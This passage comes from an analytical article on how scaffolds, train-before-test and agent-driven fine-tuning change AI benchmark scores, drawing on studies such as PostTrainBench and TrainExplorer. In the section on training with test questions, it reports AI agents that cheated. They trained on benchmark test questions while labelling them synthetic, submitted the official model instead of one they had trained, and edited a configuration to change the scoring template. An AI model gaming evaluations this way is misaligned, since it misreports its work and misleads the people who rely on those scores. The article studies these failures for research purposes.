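| GPT-4o, with o1-preview as planner | ReAct with a plan | 5 | 81 |

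In the original scaffold, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. When both used GPT-4o, Palisade's version of ReAct solved 35 more puzzles than the original scaffold in half as many attempts. Using the stronger o1-preview for planning added only three more. The scaffold therefore accounted for most of the improvement within Palisade's own tests. Palisade didn't test Gemini 1.0, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Google DeepMind's 29% came from the scaffold.

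The original scaffold was a weak baseline. It showed the model only the last five steps and cut each command's output to 500 characters. Palisade removed those restrictions, installed common hacking tools and made the model give its commands in a reliable format. An experienced tester would make many of these repairs before measuring anything.

Palisade improved its scaffold over several weeks on the same puzzles it used for the final score, and installed programs that the model had tried to use while solving them. The result refutes a claim that nobody could raise the score on these puzzles, but it doesn't measure how well the scaffold would do on new ones. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy.

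Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the scaffold had large effects across eight benchmarks. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models and typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialized scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After adjusting for cost and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did.

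These results depend heavily on the baseline, a scaffold in which the model must write Python code for every action, including a web search. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the specialized scaffolds may fit the benchmarks they are used on too closely. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether the scaffold is good or the tasks are easy. The hundredfold saving is probably best read as an example of how badly a general scaffold can suit a task.

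### Tasks that depend on the scaffold

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench isn't very sensitive to the scaffold because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that a model can solve. In their view, the model's reasoning limits the score instead. They expected scaffold changes to produce larger gains in long games with unfamiliar rules, where the model gets frequent feedback and needs to remember what it has learned.

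One experiment used five games from EdgeBench, including one about running a theme park and one about running a transport company. Each model had 12 hours to improve its play, with or without permission to rewrite its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 48.3 with a fixed scaffold and 54.7 when it could rewrite it, and GPT-5.4 went from 45.9 to 49.8, though it did slightly worse on two of the games when it could rewrite its scaffold. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the same approach raised scores by about 80%. In both experiments, the models adapted the scaffold to each game during play, so the results don't show that a scaffold adapted to one game would help on another.

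A scaffold probably helps most when it supplies something the model needs and lacks, such as feedback, memory or a search tool. Once an ordinary scaffold provides these, a more elaborate one may add little. Somasekharan and colleagues' results on fluid simulations fit this explanation, because the best scaffold they tested supplied examples and feedback.

### What averages and rankings hide

A small average effect can hide large effects on individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. On average, the effects of ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold fell within a preregistered equivalence margin of 2 points. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

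But on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that splits up the work and combines the results lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These changes average to a gain of only 1 point, so anyone relying on a particular model's score needs an equivalence result for that model. The average result may also not carry over to tests of ability, because safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves more than what it can do.

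A developer might accept that scaffolds change scores but argue that they leave the ranking of models intact. Gundlach and colleagues found that this depends on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order stayed much the same. On GAIA, the rank correlation between two scaffolds, as measured by Kendall's τ, was only 0.17. The chance that two models keep their order is

(1 + τ)/2 = (1 + 0.17)/2 ≈ 58%

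which is little better than a coin toss. On CORE-Bench Hard, where a model has to reproduce the results of published research, models that did well in one scaffold tended to do worse in Claude Code relative to the others.

Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on that benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains its models to work with Claude Code. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to every kind of task. METR found that Opus 4.5 got no clear benefit from Claude Code. On Liu and Han's hardest software repairs, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

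*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a small selection of a benchmark's tasks can predict how agents rank on the whole benchmark, where an agent is a model together with its scaffold. It reports that rankings remain stable across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The predicted order held up well for agents with new scaffolds, but predictions of their exact scores became much less accurate. This does not contradict the GAIA result, because the order of agents can be predictable even if moving a model to another scaffold changes its place.

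## Experiments that train every model on the task before testing

Companies give their models different amounts of practice on exam-style questions and rarely say how much. One model can therefore beat another on a benchmark just because it is more familiar with the task. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proposed train-before-test, in which every model gets the same task-relevant training before scoring. Models that had little practice should then catch up, so the remaining differences depend more on ability.

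The researchers ran these experiments to compare models more fairly, not to test resistance claims, but the results also show how training affects scores on about two dozen public benchmarks. All the models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters.

### Newer and older models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested 56 base models, which are trained to predict text but not separately trained to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to models' initial training text. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating, because it doesn't require any of the test's own questions.

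Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers adjusted for that with a regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used for the model's initial training (pretraining), c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power.

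That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the advantage was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the training, and many that had scored no better than guessing improved by ten points or more.

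Again, the lack of a significant gap does not show that the models are equal. In a slightly different version of the regression, the remaining gap has a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +1 on MMLU, which is close to showing equivalence, but from about −6 to +6 on GSM8K. Newer models could still have an advantage of several points on GSM8K, though far less than 19.

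A control experiment supports the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each larger older model and left another unchanged, which created gaps of 9 and 22 points, slightly larger than the real ones. When they trained both copies, the gaps shrank to about half a point, so the method can remove an advantage created by fine-tuning.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model normally doesn't see a list of options. The scoring program checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With this scoring, newer models had an advantage of about a point at most. The advantage grew to 11 or 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' advantage from 7 points to less than one. If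 newer models had memorized the answers, they would probably have done better in both formats, so practice with multiple choice seems the better explanation.

These results suggest that scores near chance are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Before the extra training, older models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining to beat guessing on MMLU, which corresponds to Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 questions, they needed about a twentieth as much, around the level of Pythia 410M, so the smaller Pythia models' original scores were not a ceiling on their performance.

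The method assumes that every model gets enough training on the task for its gains to level off. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat older models catching up as some evidence of this. They also gave the newer models a better-chosen learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model, and the gap on MMLU still stayed within half a point.

The results are consistent with progress in model development after 2023. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computing power to train but costs much more to run.

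### Do benchmarks agree on which model is better?

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 50,000 examples from the benchmark's training set. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that performed best on separate validation questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

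They then ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. Without training, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. With training, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without training, raised τ to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from training.

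Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagree on more than a third of pairs of models. Among models with 9 to 10 billion parameters, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within these groups because computing power, the main thing that separates the models, hardly varies there. But people often have to choose between models of similar size, and the method helps them much less than the headline figure suggests.

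The study can't show how common resistance to training is, because the researchers excluded five benchmarks on which more than 20% of the models failed to improve after fine-tuning. Most of those models had under half a billion parameters and may have been too weak, but the excluded benchmarks are the most relevant to the question of resistance. When training didn't improve a model on one of the remaining 24 benchmarks, the researchers reported its untrained score, so the results also omit any drop in score caused by training.

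### A score can move and still be informative

A benchmark can be useful even if training raises its scores. Suppose two models score 30% and 45%, and the same training raises both by 25 points. This disproves a claim that training can't raise the score, but the benchmark still ranks the models in the same order. If training raised the first model to 70% and the second to 50%, the untrained scores would have been misleading. The trained scores could still be a good guide to which model would do better on other benchmarks after similar training.

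Zhang and colleagues' results are mostly encouraging for people who want to compare models they plan to train further. They don't help someone decide whether a model is below a danger threshold, because that depends on the size of the score, and a stable ranking doesn't show how many points training could add.

A tester who fine-tunes only a recent model may find almost no gain because the developer has already trained it on similar tasks. The benchmark would then look resistant, even though an older model could gain 20 points on it. An independent test should therefore include some models with little training on such tasks and report each model's gain separately.

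### Training without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so testers have to use substitutes, and the choice of substitute can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. A tester who picked the worst source could easily conclude that the benchmark resists training.

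Wang and Heckel instead train the model with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, using the correct answer to only one of them. In the first stage, the model practices on that question, which teaches it what a proper response looks like. In the second, it answers each remaining question many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times (Wang and Heckel used 32). It answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Each 12 earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.625. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so the model moves toward always answering 12.

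Training raises the model's accuracy on this question from 62.5% toward 100% if 12 is correct, but lowers it from 25% toward zero if 15 is correct. The model gets no feedback on which answer is correct, so this stage mainly trains it to give its usual answer more consistently. That raises the score as long as the usual answer is right more often than not.

The reward also has a loophole, since a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Wang and Heckel observed this when they skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis. A small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. The training succeeded when it began with the single worked question.

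The choice of that question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point across three random picks, much less than the 16-point difference with supervised training. The comparison is a little unfair to supervised training, because picking another question from the same benchmark is a smaller change than switching to a different source of training data.

### How much of the reported gains remained

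Wang and Heckel then asked whether fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math really reason better than the base model, as their developers' scores suggest. At 7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned versions' reported scores were on average 27 points higher than the base model's. After every model went through the two-stage training, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat some of the fine-tuned ones. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four sets of math problems.

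The 27 points come from earlier papers, however, and Wang and Heckel didn't rerun those tests. The prompts, length limits and scoring may have differed, so the training may not account for the whole change. Their results for a base model derived from Llama 3.2 3B and a fine-tuned version of it show the problem:

| MATH500 accuracy (%) | Reported in earlier work | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
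| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned version | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap (points) | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The fine-tuned version apparently got worse. Either the extra training harmed it or the two tests were run differently. One question with a known answer can hardly have taught the base model enough mathematics to explain its large rise. It probably had most of the ability already but failed to give answers in a format the scoring program accepted, so the 0.6% baseline was a poor measure of what it could do.

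DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, still consistently outperformed the base model after both were trained on the task. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a stronger model can add reasoning ability that training on the task doesn't. The real advantage may be larger, because their tests limited responses to about 3,000 tokens or fewer and such models tend to reason at length.

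Because the second stage uses the test questions, the models might have adapted to those particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested on the other 250. Every model's accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, though scores were slightly lower on the unseen half. This is good evidence against overfitting on MATH500, but they report no such check for the medical test.

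In that test, MIMIC-CDM, models diagnose patients from their history, physical examination, laboratory results and scans. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9% before the training, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after it. MedGemma 4B, a medical version that could already follow instructions, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 reached about the same accuracy as doctors had in an earlier study.

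Those models were trained on the test's own cases, though without the diagnoses, so the comparison with doctors isn't quite fair. The low scores before training matter more, because a hospital that relied on them would have seriously underestimated several of these models.

In one comparison on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, while supervised training took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming tasks because two correct programs can look different, so agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness. It also requires the test questions, which the developer of a private benchmark may refuse to share.

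### Does the training teach the ability?

One objection to train-before-test is that it may give models new abilities. A model trained on 600,000 math problems has probably learned some mathematics as well as the format of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues reply with evidence from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They ranked the models by their perplexity on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research abstracts, all from 2025, too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, this ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. They conclude that the consistent rankings reflect something already in the models, which they call "potential", rather than the fine-tuning.

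This is a good answer to the narrower objection that fine-tuning creates the ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning taught them nothing. A model that predicts text better may also learn more from the same training data, so the rankings could agree even if every model had learned a lot. The evidence is also weaker for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, for which τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction training improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. That is plausible, but it means their reply works mainly for base models.

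Other results are better evidence that the models already had some of the ability before training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nearly eliminated the newer models' advantage on MMLU by changing the question format, without any training. Wang and Heckel's models saw only one correct answer, which could have taught them little, though practice on hundreds of other questions could still have strengthened useful habits of reasoning.

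The distinction matters to someone who wants to know what the untrained model could already do, but hardly matters for misuse or for a claim that training can't raise the score. Researchers can test for existing abilities more directly by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing how little training is needed to restore it.

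## Experiments that fine-tune for one benchmark

Train-before-test gives every model the same training so that the models can be compared fairly. To find out how far one score can rise, researchers have to train for that benchmark alone and keep trying different methods. This takes engineers a lot of time, and much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that do the training.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to raise a small model's score on one benchmark. The agents had internet access and could run the benchmark's scoring program, but they had to find or write their own training data and build the training program without starter code or a suggested method. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the scoring program, or submitting a model not trained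 from the one supplied.

The four models were the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma 3 4B. The seven benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA, AIME 2025, HumanEval, BFCL, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard and an easier version of HealthBench. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics competition, HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and HealthBench tests health advice. BFCL tests function calling, in which the model turns a request into a correctly written command for a piece of software. GPT-5-mini graded the answers on Arena-Hard and HealthBench.

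Rank and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents can do AI research, so they had no obvious stake in whether GSM8K or GPQA resists training. Their results are therefore a fairly independent test of the target benchmarks, at least for small models. Each attempt is also cheap, because the processor costs at most about $30.

### Scores after ten hours

The table shows percentages averaged over the four base models. The official versions are those the models' developers trained to follow instructions.

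| Benchmark | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of any agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (easy) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
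| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 42.4 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | – | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had the highest average of any agent. It raised scores by 74 points on BFCL but only about 3 on AIME, so the two benchmarks' developers could have cited the same experiment for opposite conclusions about fine-tuning.

The weighted average is easier to interpret than it looks. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the gap between the official and the zero-shot score, so a point on AIME counts three times as much as a point on BFCL. If R is the share of that gap that an agent recovers on a benchmark, the weights make the overall score equal to

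7.5 + 43.6 × (average R over the seven benchmarks)

where 43.6 is the difference between 51.1 and 7.5. Opus 4.6 therefore recovered 36% of the gap on average, with 89% on BFCL and 12% on AIME. Few-shot prompting recovered 24% without any training.

In a few cases an agent beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's own version scores 67%, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version. These results are less surprising given that the agents had only one target, while the official models had to be good at many things. Rank and colleagues also count Gemma's 33% on GPQA as a win over the official version's 31%. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the result was picked from many runs, so the difference could easily be luck.

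### How much of the gain is format

The few-shot column changes how to interpret the agents' results, because going from zero-shot to few-shot prompting adds 10.6 points to the average, about two thirds of the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 gained. Rank and colleagues expected something like this. They think getting from 7.5% to around 30% should be relatively easy, because a base model can often produce the right answer but in the wrong format.

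Opus 4.6's lead over few-shot prompting is 5.1 points, and BFCL contributes 5.5 of them. On the other six benchmarks taken together, Opus did slightly worse than a prompt with a few solved examples. (Part of that shortfall comes from penalties for cheating.)

The few-shot test also left out the chat template, a set of markers that the standard test uses to separate the user's message from the model's reply. This probably matters, because the GSM8K score rose from 20.4% to 45.0% even though the standard GSM8K prompt already contains ten solved examples, despite the column heading. The rise therefore can't come from adding examples to a prompt that had none, and the most likely cause is dropping the template.

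On GPQA, a model that answers every question with a random letter gets 25%. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to give a usable answer, so training could have added 16.5 points without teaching them any science. Only a score above 25% suggests that a model used some knowledge, and the best agent exceeded 25% by 3 points.

How much format matters also depends on the model. Few-shot prompting doubles Qwen3-4B's average, weighted as in the benchmark, from 14.3% to 28.7%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results in which GPT-5.5, a later agent, trained the same model for up to ten hours and reached 29.6%. For Gemma 3 4B, few-shot prompting gives only 10.3%, while GPT-5.5's training gives 26.6%. Testing only the Qwen model could therefore suggest that training adds almost nothing to a good prompt.

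BFCL's 74-point gain may also come mostly from format, even though few-shot prompting gave almost no gain there. Three of the four models scored exactly zero with the few-shot prompt, including Qwen3-4B, which got 74% on GSM8K with its few-shot prompt. A model that can solve that many word problems can presumably copy a city's name from a request into a command, so it more likely scored zero because it didn't write the command in the exact form the scoring program requires. If so, the few-shot prompts failed to convey that form.

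Rank and colleagues showed that training can greatly raise a model's BFCL score, which is enough to refute a claim that it can't. But they scored each trained model only on its target benchmark, so their results don't show what the models learned. They also had no format-only control, meaning a model trained on function calls too simple to teach anything except the notation, which would have helped answer that question.

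### Training on the test questions

Some agents broke the rules. A separate AI judge, built on GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run, and any run it flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score. In one round of auditing, it flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

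The crudest method was to download the benchmark and train on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a code comment giving overfitting as the purpose. Other agents put test questions directly into their scripts and labelled them synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 once copied HumanEval functions and renamed them, but kept their logic and test cases. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training after repeated failures and submitted the official instruction-tuned Qwen model.

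Some of this was accidental. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without identifying them as test data. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval. A human engineer could make either mistake, so an outside tester who reports a large gain should check the training data even when everyone acted in good faith.

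Giving flagged runs the untrained score is a sensible penalty in a contest between agents, but it biases estimates of how much training can help. Opus 4.6 had 12 runs on HumanEval and received 8 flags for that benchmark. If each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of the runs were given the untrained score. The unflagged runs may then have averaged close to 50%, about twice the 24.7% in the table. Someone studying resistance to fine-tuning would drop or repeat the flagged runs.

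The judge can also miss things, and some tactics were hard to classify. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote training data to match. Gemini 3 Pro trained SmolLM3-3B with the wrong chat template, then edited the model's configuration file so that the scoring program would treat it as a different kind of model and use the template from training. That edit amounts to changing the prompt, which the fixed template was meant to prevent.

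### Choosing a model on the test questions

Even agents that obeyed the rules could run the scoring program on the target benchmark as often as they liked and submit whichever version of their model scored best. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Opus 4.5 scored its HumanEval model on 150 of the test questions, got 28.7%, trained again and got 37.3%. Agents could use the test questions to choose a model, though not to train it, so part of the final score may be luck.

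This hardly matters for a gain of 74 points, but it does matter on GPQA. Suppose an agent trains eight versions of a model that have all learned to answer with a letter and know no science. Each has an expected score of 25%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75/448) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

and the best of eight random draws lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would score about 28%, which is what the best agent got. That is close to a worst case, because many agents made fewer attempts, and agents could also test on only some of the questions. Qwen3-4B's 29.9% with few-shot prompting also suggests that at least one of the models knows a little of the material. Still, the 3 points above chance are very weak evidence that training taught these models any science.

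AIME contains only 30 questions, so the best agent's score of 5% means that the trained models solved one or two each. A test that small can't support a claim that the benchmark resists fine-tuning. Even if training changed the result on only 5% of questions, it would take roughly 500 questions to show that the score had moved by less than 3 points.

### Later agents

Scores rose quickly after the March 2026 paper. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML that year already gives 27.9% for the best agent, up from 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, compares 13 agents on the same seven benchmarks and four base models. These are the best results by benchmark, in percent:

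| Benchmark | Best agent, March | Best agent, November | Agent with the best November score | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 11.7 | Claude Code with Kimi K3 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 10.2 | 36.7 | Claude Code with Kimi K3 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 75.9 | 96.8 | AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 28.0 | 31.8 | TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 55.9 | 78.5 | TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 87.0 |
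| HealthBench (easy) | 18.8 | 31.8 | Claude Code with Kimi K3 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 42.4 | 64.0 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.5 |

The agent that the November paper introduces had the highest overall score, 39.0%, which is 72% of the way from the untrained models' score to the official models' score. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%, or 66% of the way, so the evidence of progress doesn't depend on researchers' tests of their own system.

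The test itself doesn't seem to have become easier. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in March and 19.0% in the November comparison, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.6% to 22.0%. (The newer figures do vary a little between papers. Claude Opus 4.8 has 32.9% in one and 33.8% in another.)

Format can no longer explain most of these gains. The best scores on GSM8K, HealthBench and HumanEval are now well above what few-shot prompting achieved, and the GPQA score is 7 points above chance. The AIME score is still far below those of the official models, but at 11.7% it equals about 3.5 correct answers out of 30 instead of 1.5. In March, a developer could have cited AIME or Arena-Hard as benchmarks that ten hours of training barely affects. By November, that was clearly false for Arena-Hard and looked doubtful for AIME.

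A score that has levelled off is good evidence of resistance only if the tester has tried methods that differ from one another. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Opus 4.5's average levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Opus 4.5 finished at 17.1%. Other agents have since more than doubled that score with the same models and the same ten hours, so Opus 4.5 had stopped finding improvements when much higher scores were still possible.

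The agents in the March study tried very few training methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and most only adjusted the data and settings between attempts. Sonnet 4.6 added reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, and no other agent used it. *Athanor* (2026), which studies teams of agents that train models, reports a similarly narrow search in which its team converged on one body of training data.

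*TrainExplorer* tries to fix this by first having one agent list training methods from more than 300 papers. Later agents then change one part of the recipe at a time to tell what helped. The system switched to a different strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With both using GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, removing either feature lowered the score by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

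That design also worsens the problem of selecting a model by its score on the test questions. After each round, one of the system's agents studies how the model's answers to individual questions changed, and the system returns the model with the highest score. If those questions are the benchmark's own, as the standard set-up allows, some of the system's advantage may not carry over to new questions.

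Another method that helps is distillation, which trains the small model on answers written by a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used a larger teacher, while GLM-5.2 did in 2 runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 10. Most of DeepSeek's distillation runs were on HealthBench or Arena-Hard, which have no short correct answers to copy from a public dataset. Gao and colleagues worry that distillation lets an agent raise its score with a fairly simple strategy, but the strategy's simplicity doesn't matter when testing whether a benchmark resists fine-tuning.

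### Why a failed run is weak evidence

The same agent could get very different results on one benchmark. On BFCL, Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 18 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 41 points. Some of that spread comes from the penalties, but agents also failed for ordinary reasons, such as stopping after two or three of their ten hours or running out of time during training.

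In the November results, Grok 4.5, working in Cursor, scored 10.4% on AIME, among the best results so far on the hardest benchmark in the set. But it scored 1.5% on BFCL, the same as the untrained models, even though training has helped more on BFCL than on any other benchmark. Kimi K3, which had the best scores on three other benchmarks, scored only 9.7% on BFCL. Anyone who had relied on Grok 4.5 alone would have reported that fine-tuning doesn't improve BFCL scores at all.

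Even successful agents fail most of the time. Gao and colleagues counted how many completed rounds of training led to an improvement across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Agent's model | Completed rounds of training | Rounds that improved the result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 112 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 108 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 57 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 98 | 49% |

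Improvements get harder to find after the early gains, so we can't infer from these shares how often a first attempt fails. But they are a reason to treat a developer's test of a single training recipe, as in *RELIC* and *RealMath*, as weak evidence.

Fine-tuning often fails for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. For example, a base model has to learn to produce a special token that ends its answer. If the training program mishandles this token, the model keeps generating text until it is cut off. Gao and colleagues found this fault in 23 of 100 sampled attempts by frontier models. The agent had used too little data in 22 of the 100. Adding written guidance about common mistakes reduced those numbers to 14 and 3.

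The agent's scaffold also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, and the OpenCode score is no better than leaving the models untrained. In November, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0% in Codex and 26.9% with AutoTrainess, which gives the agent a fixed workflow based on human experience of training models.

### Changed sets of tasks

Several later papers reuse parts of the same test, and their numbers are easy to confuse with the original ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, train one model for six benchmarks at once, leaving out Arena-Hard. They average the scores on the two benchmarks in each of three subject areas, then average the three areas. Opus 4.6's results from March would come to 31.8% by that formula instead of 23.2%.

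The choice of method made a large difference in that setting. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, Liu and colleagues got Qwen3-1.7B to 41.1%, while the better of two existing methods reached 15.4%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the larger Qwen3-4B, the scores were 53.8% and 40.8%. Their system has the agent list its options for data, processing and training settings, then uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next combination. The comparison comes from the system's developers, but a 26-point difference between methods on the same small model shows how much a null result could depend on the method.

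Rank and colleagues warn that ten hours of training for one benchmark produces a narrower, less general model. If joint training can improve a single model's scores on six benchmarks at once, the gains don't require a separate specialized model for each benchmark, though they may still depend on familiarity with the six formats.

### Fine-tuning larger models

All the models in these experiments have at most 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model's score would respond. Some evidence on larger models comes from researchers who fine-tuned the agents that PostTrainBench tests. An agent's score on that benchmark can also rise with training.

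Gao and colleagues built 281 training tasks in which an agent has to improve a small model on a dataset. They recorded frontier models working on these tasks, kept 324 good sessions and trained two Qwen models to imitate them. On PostTrainBench, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.7% to 16.5%. The 35-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the scores of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same set-up. All these agents ran on a weaker processor than the official one, so the before-and-after figures are more reliable than comparisons with scores from other papers.

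Part of the improvement was in basic competence. The 35-billion-parameter model completed at least one successful training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before the training and in all 28 afterwards. The share of its training rounds that improved the result also rose, from 25% to 35%. The gain is probably a mixture of task familiarity and better judgment about experiments.

The agent's score depended heavily on how the researchers selected the recorded sessions for training. They tested this on a shorter version of the benchmark with 12 combinations, where 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means as good as the official version. The untrained agent scored 5.8. Training on sessions that avoided known bad habits raised the score to 30.7, and training on sessions that had improved the small model raised it to 26.1. Training on sessions that met both criteria raised it to 53.3, about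 twice the gain from either criterion alone.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *RSI-Prime* with GLM-5.3, a much larger model. They trained it on 350 complete records of model-training experiments, and its score rose from 36.6% to 45.6%. When they also excluded the steps that showed poor decisions, it reached 48.2%. These figures cover six tasks instead of seven, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39.0% from November. But a gain of almost 12 points for a strong recent model suggests that the effect of targeted fine-tuning isn't limited to very small models.

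### The benchmarks left out

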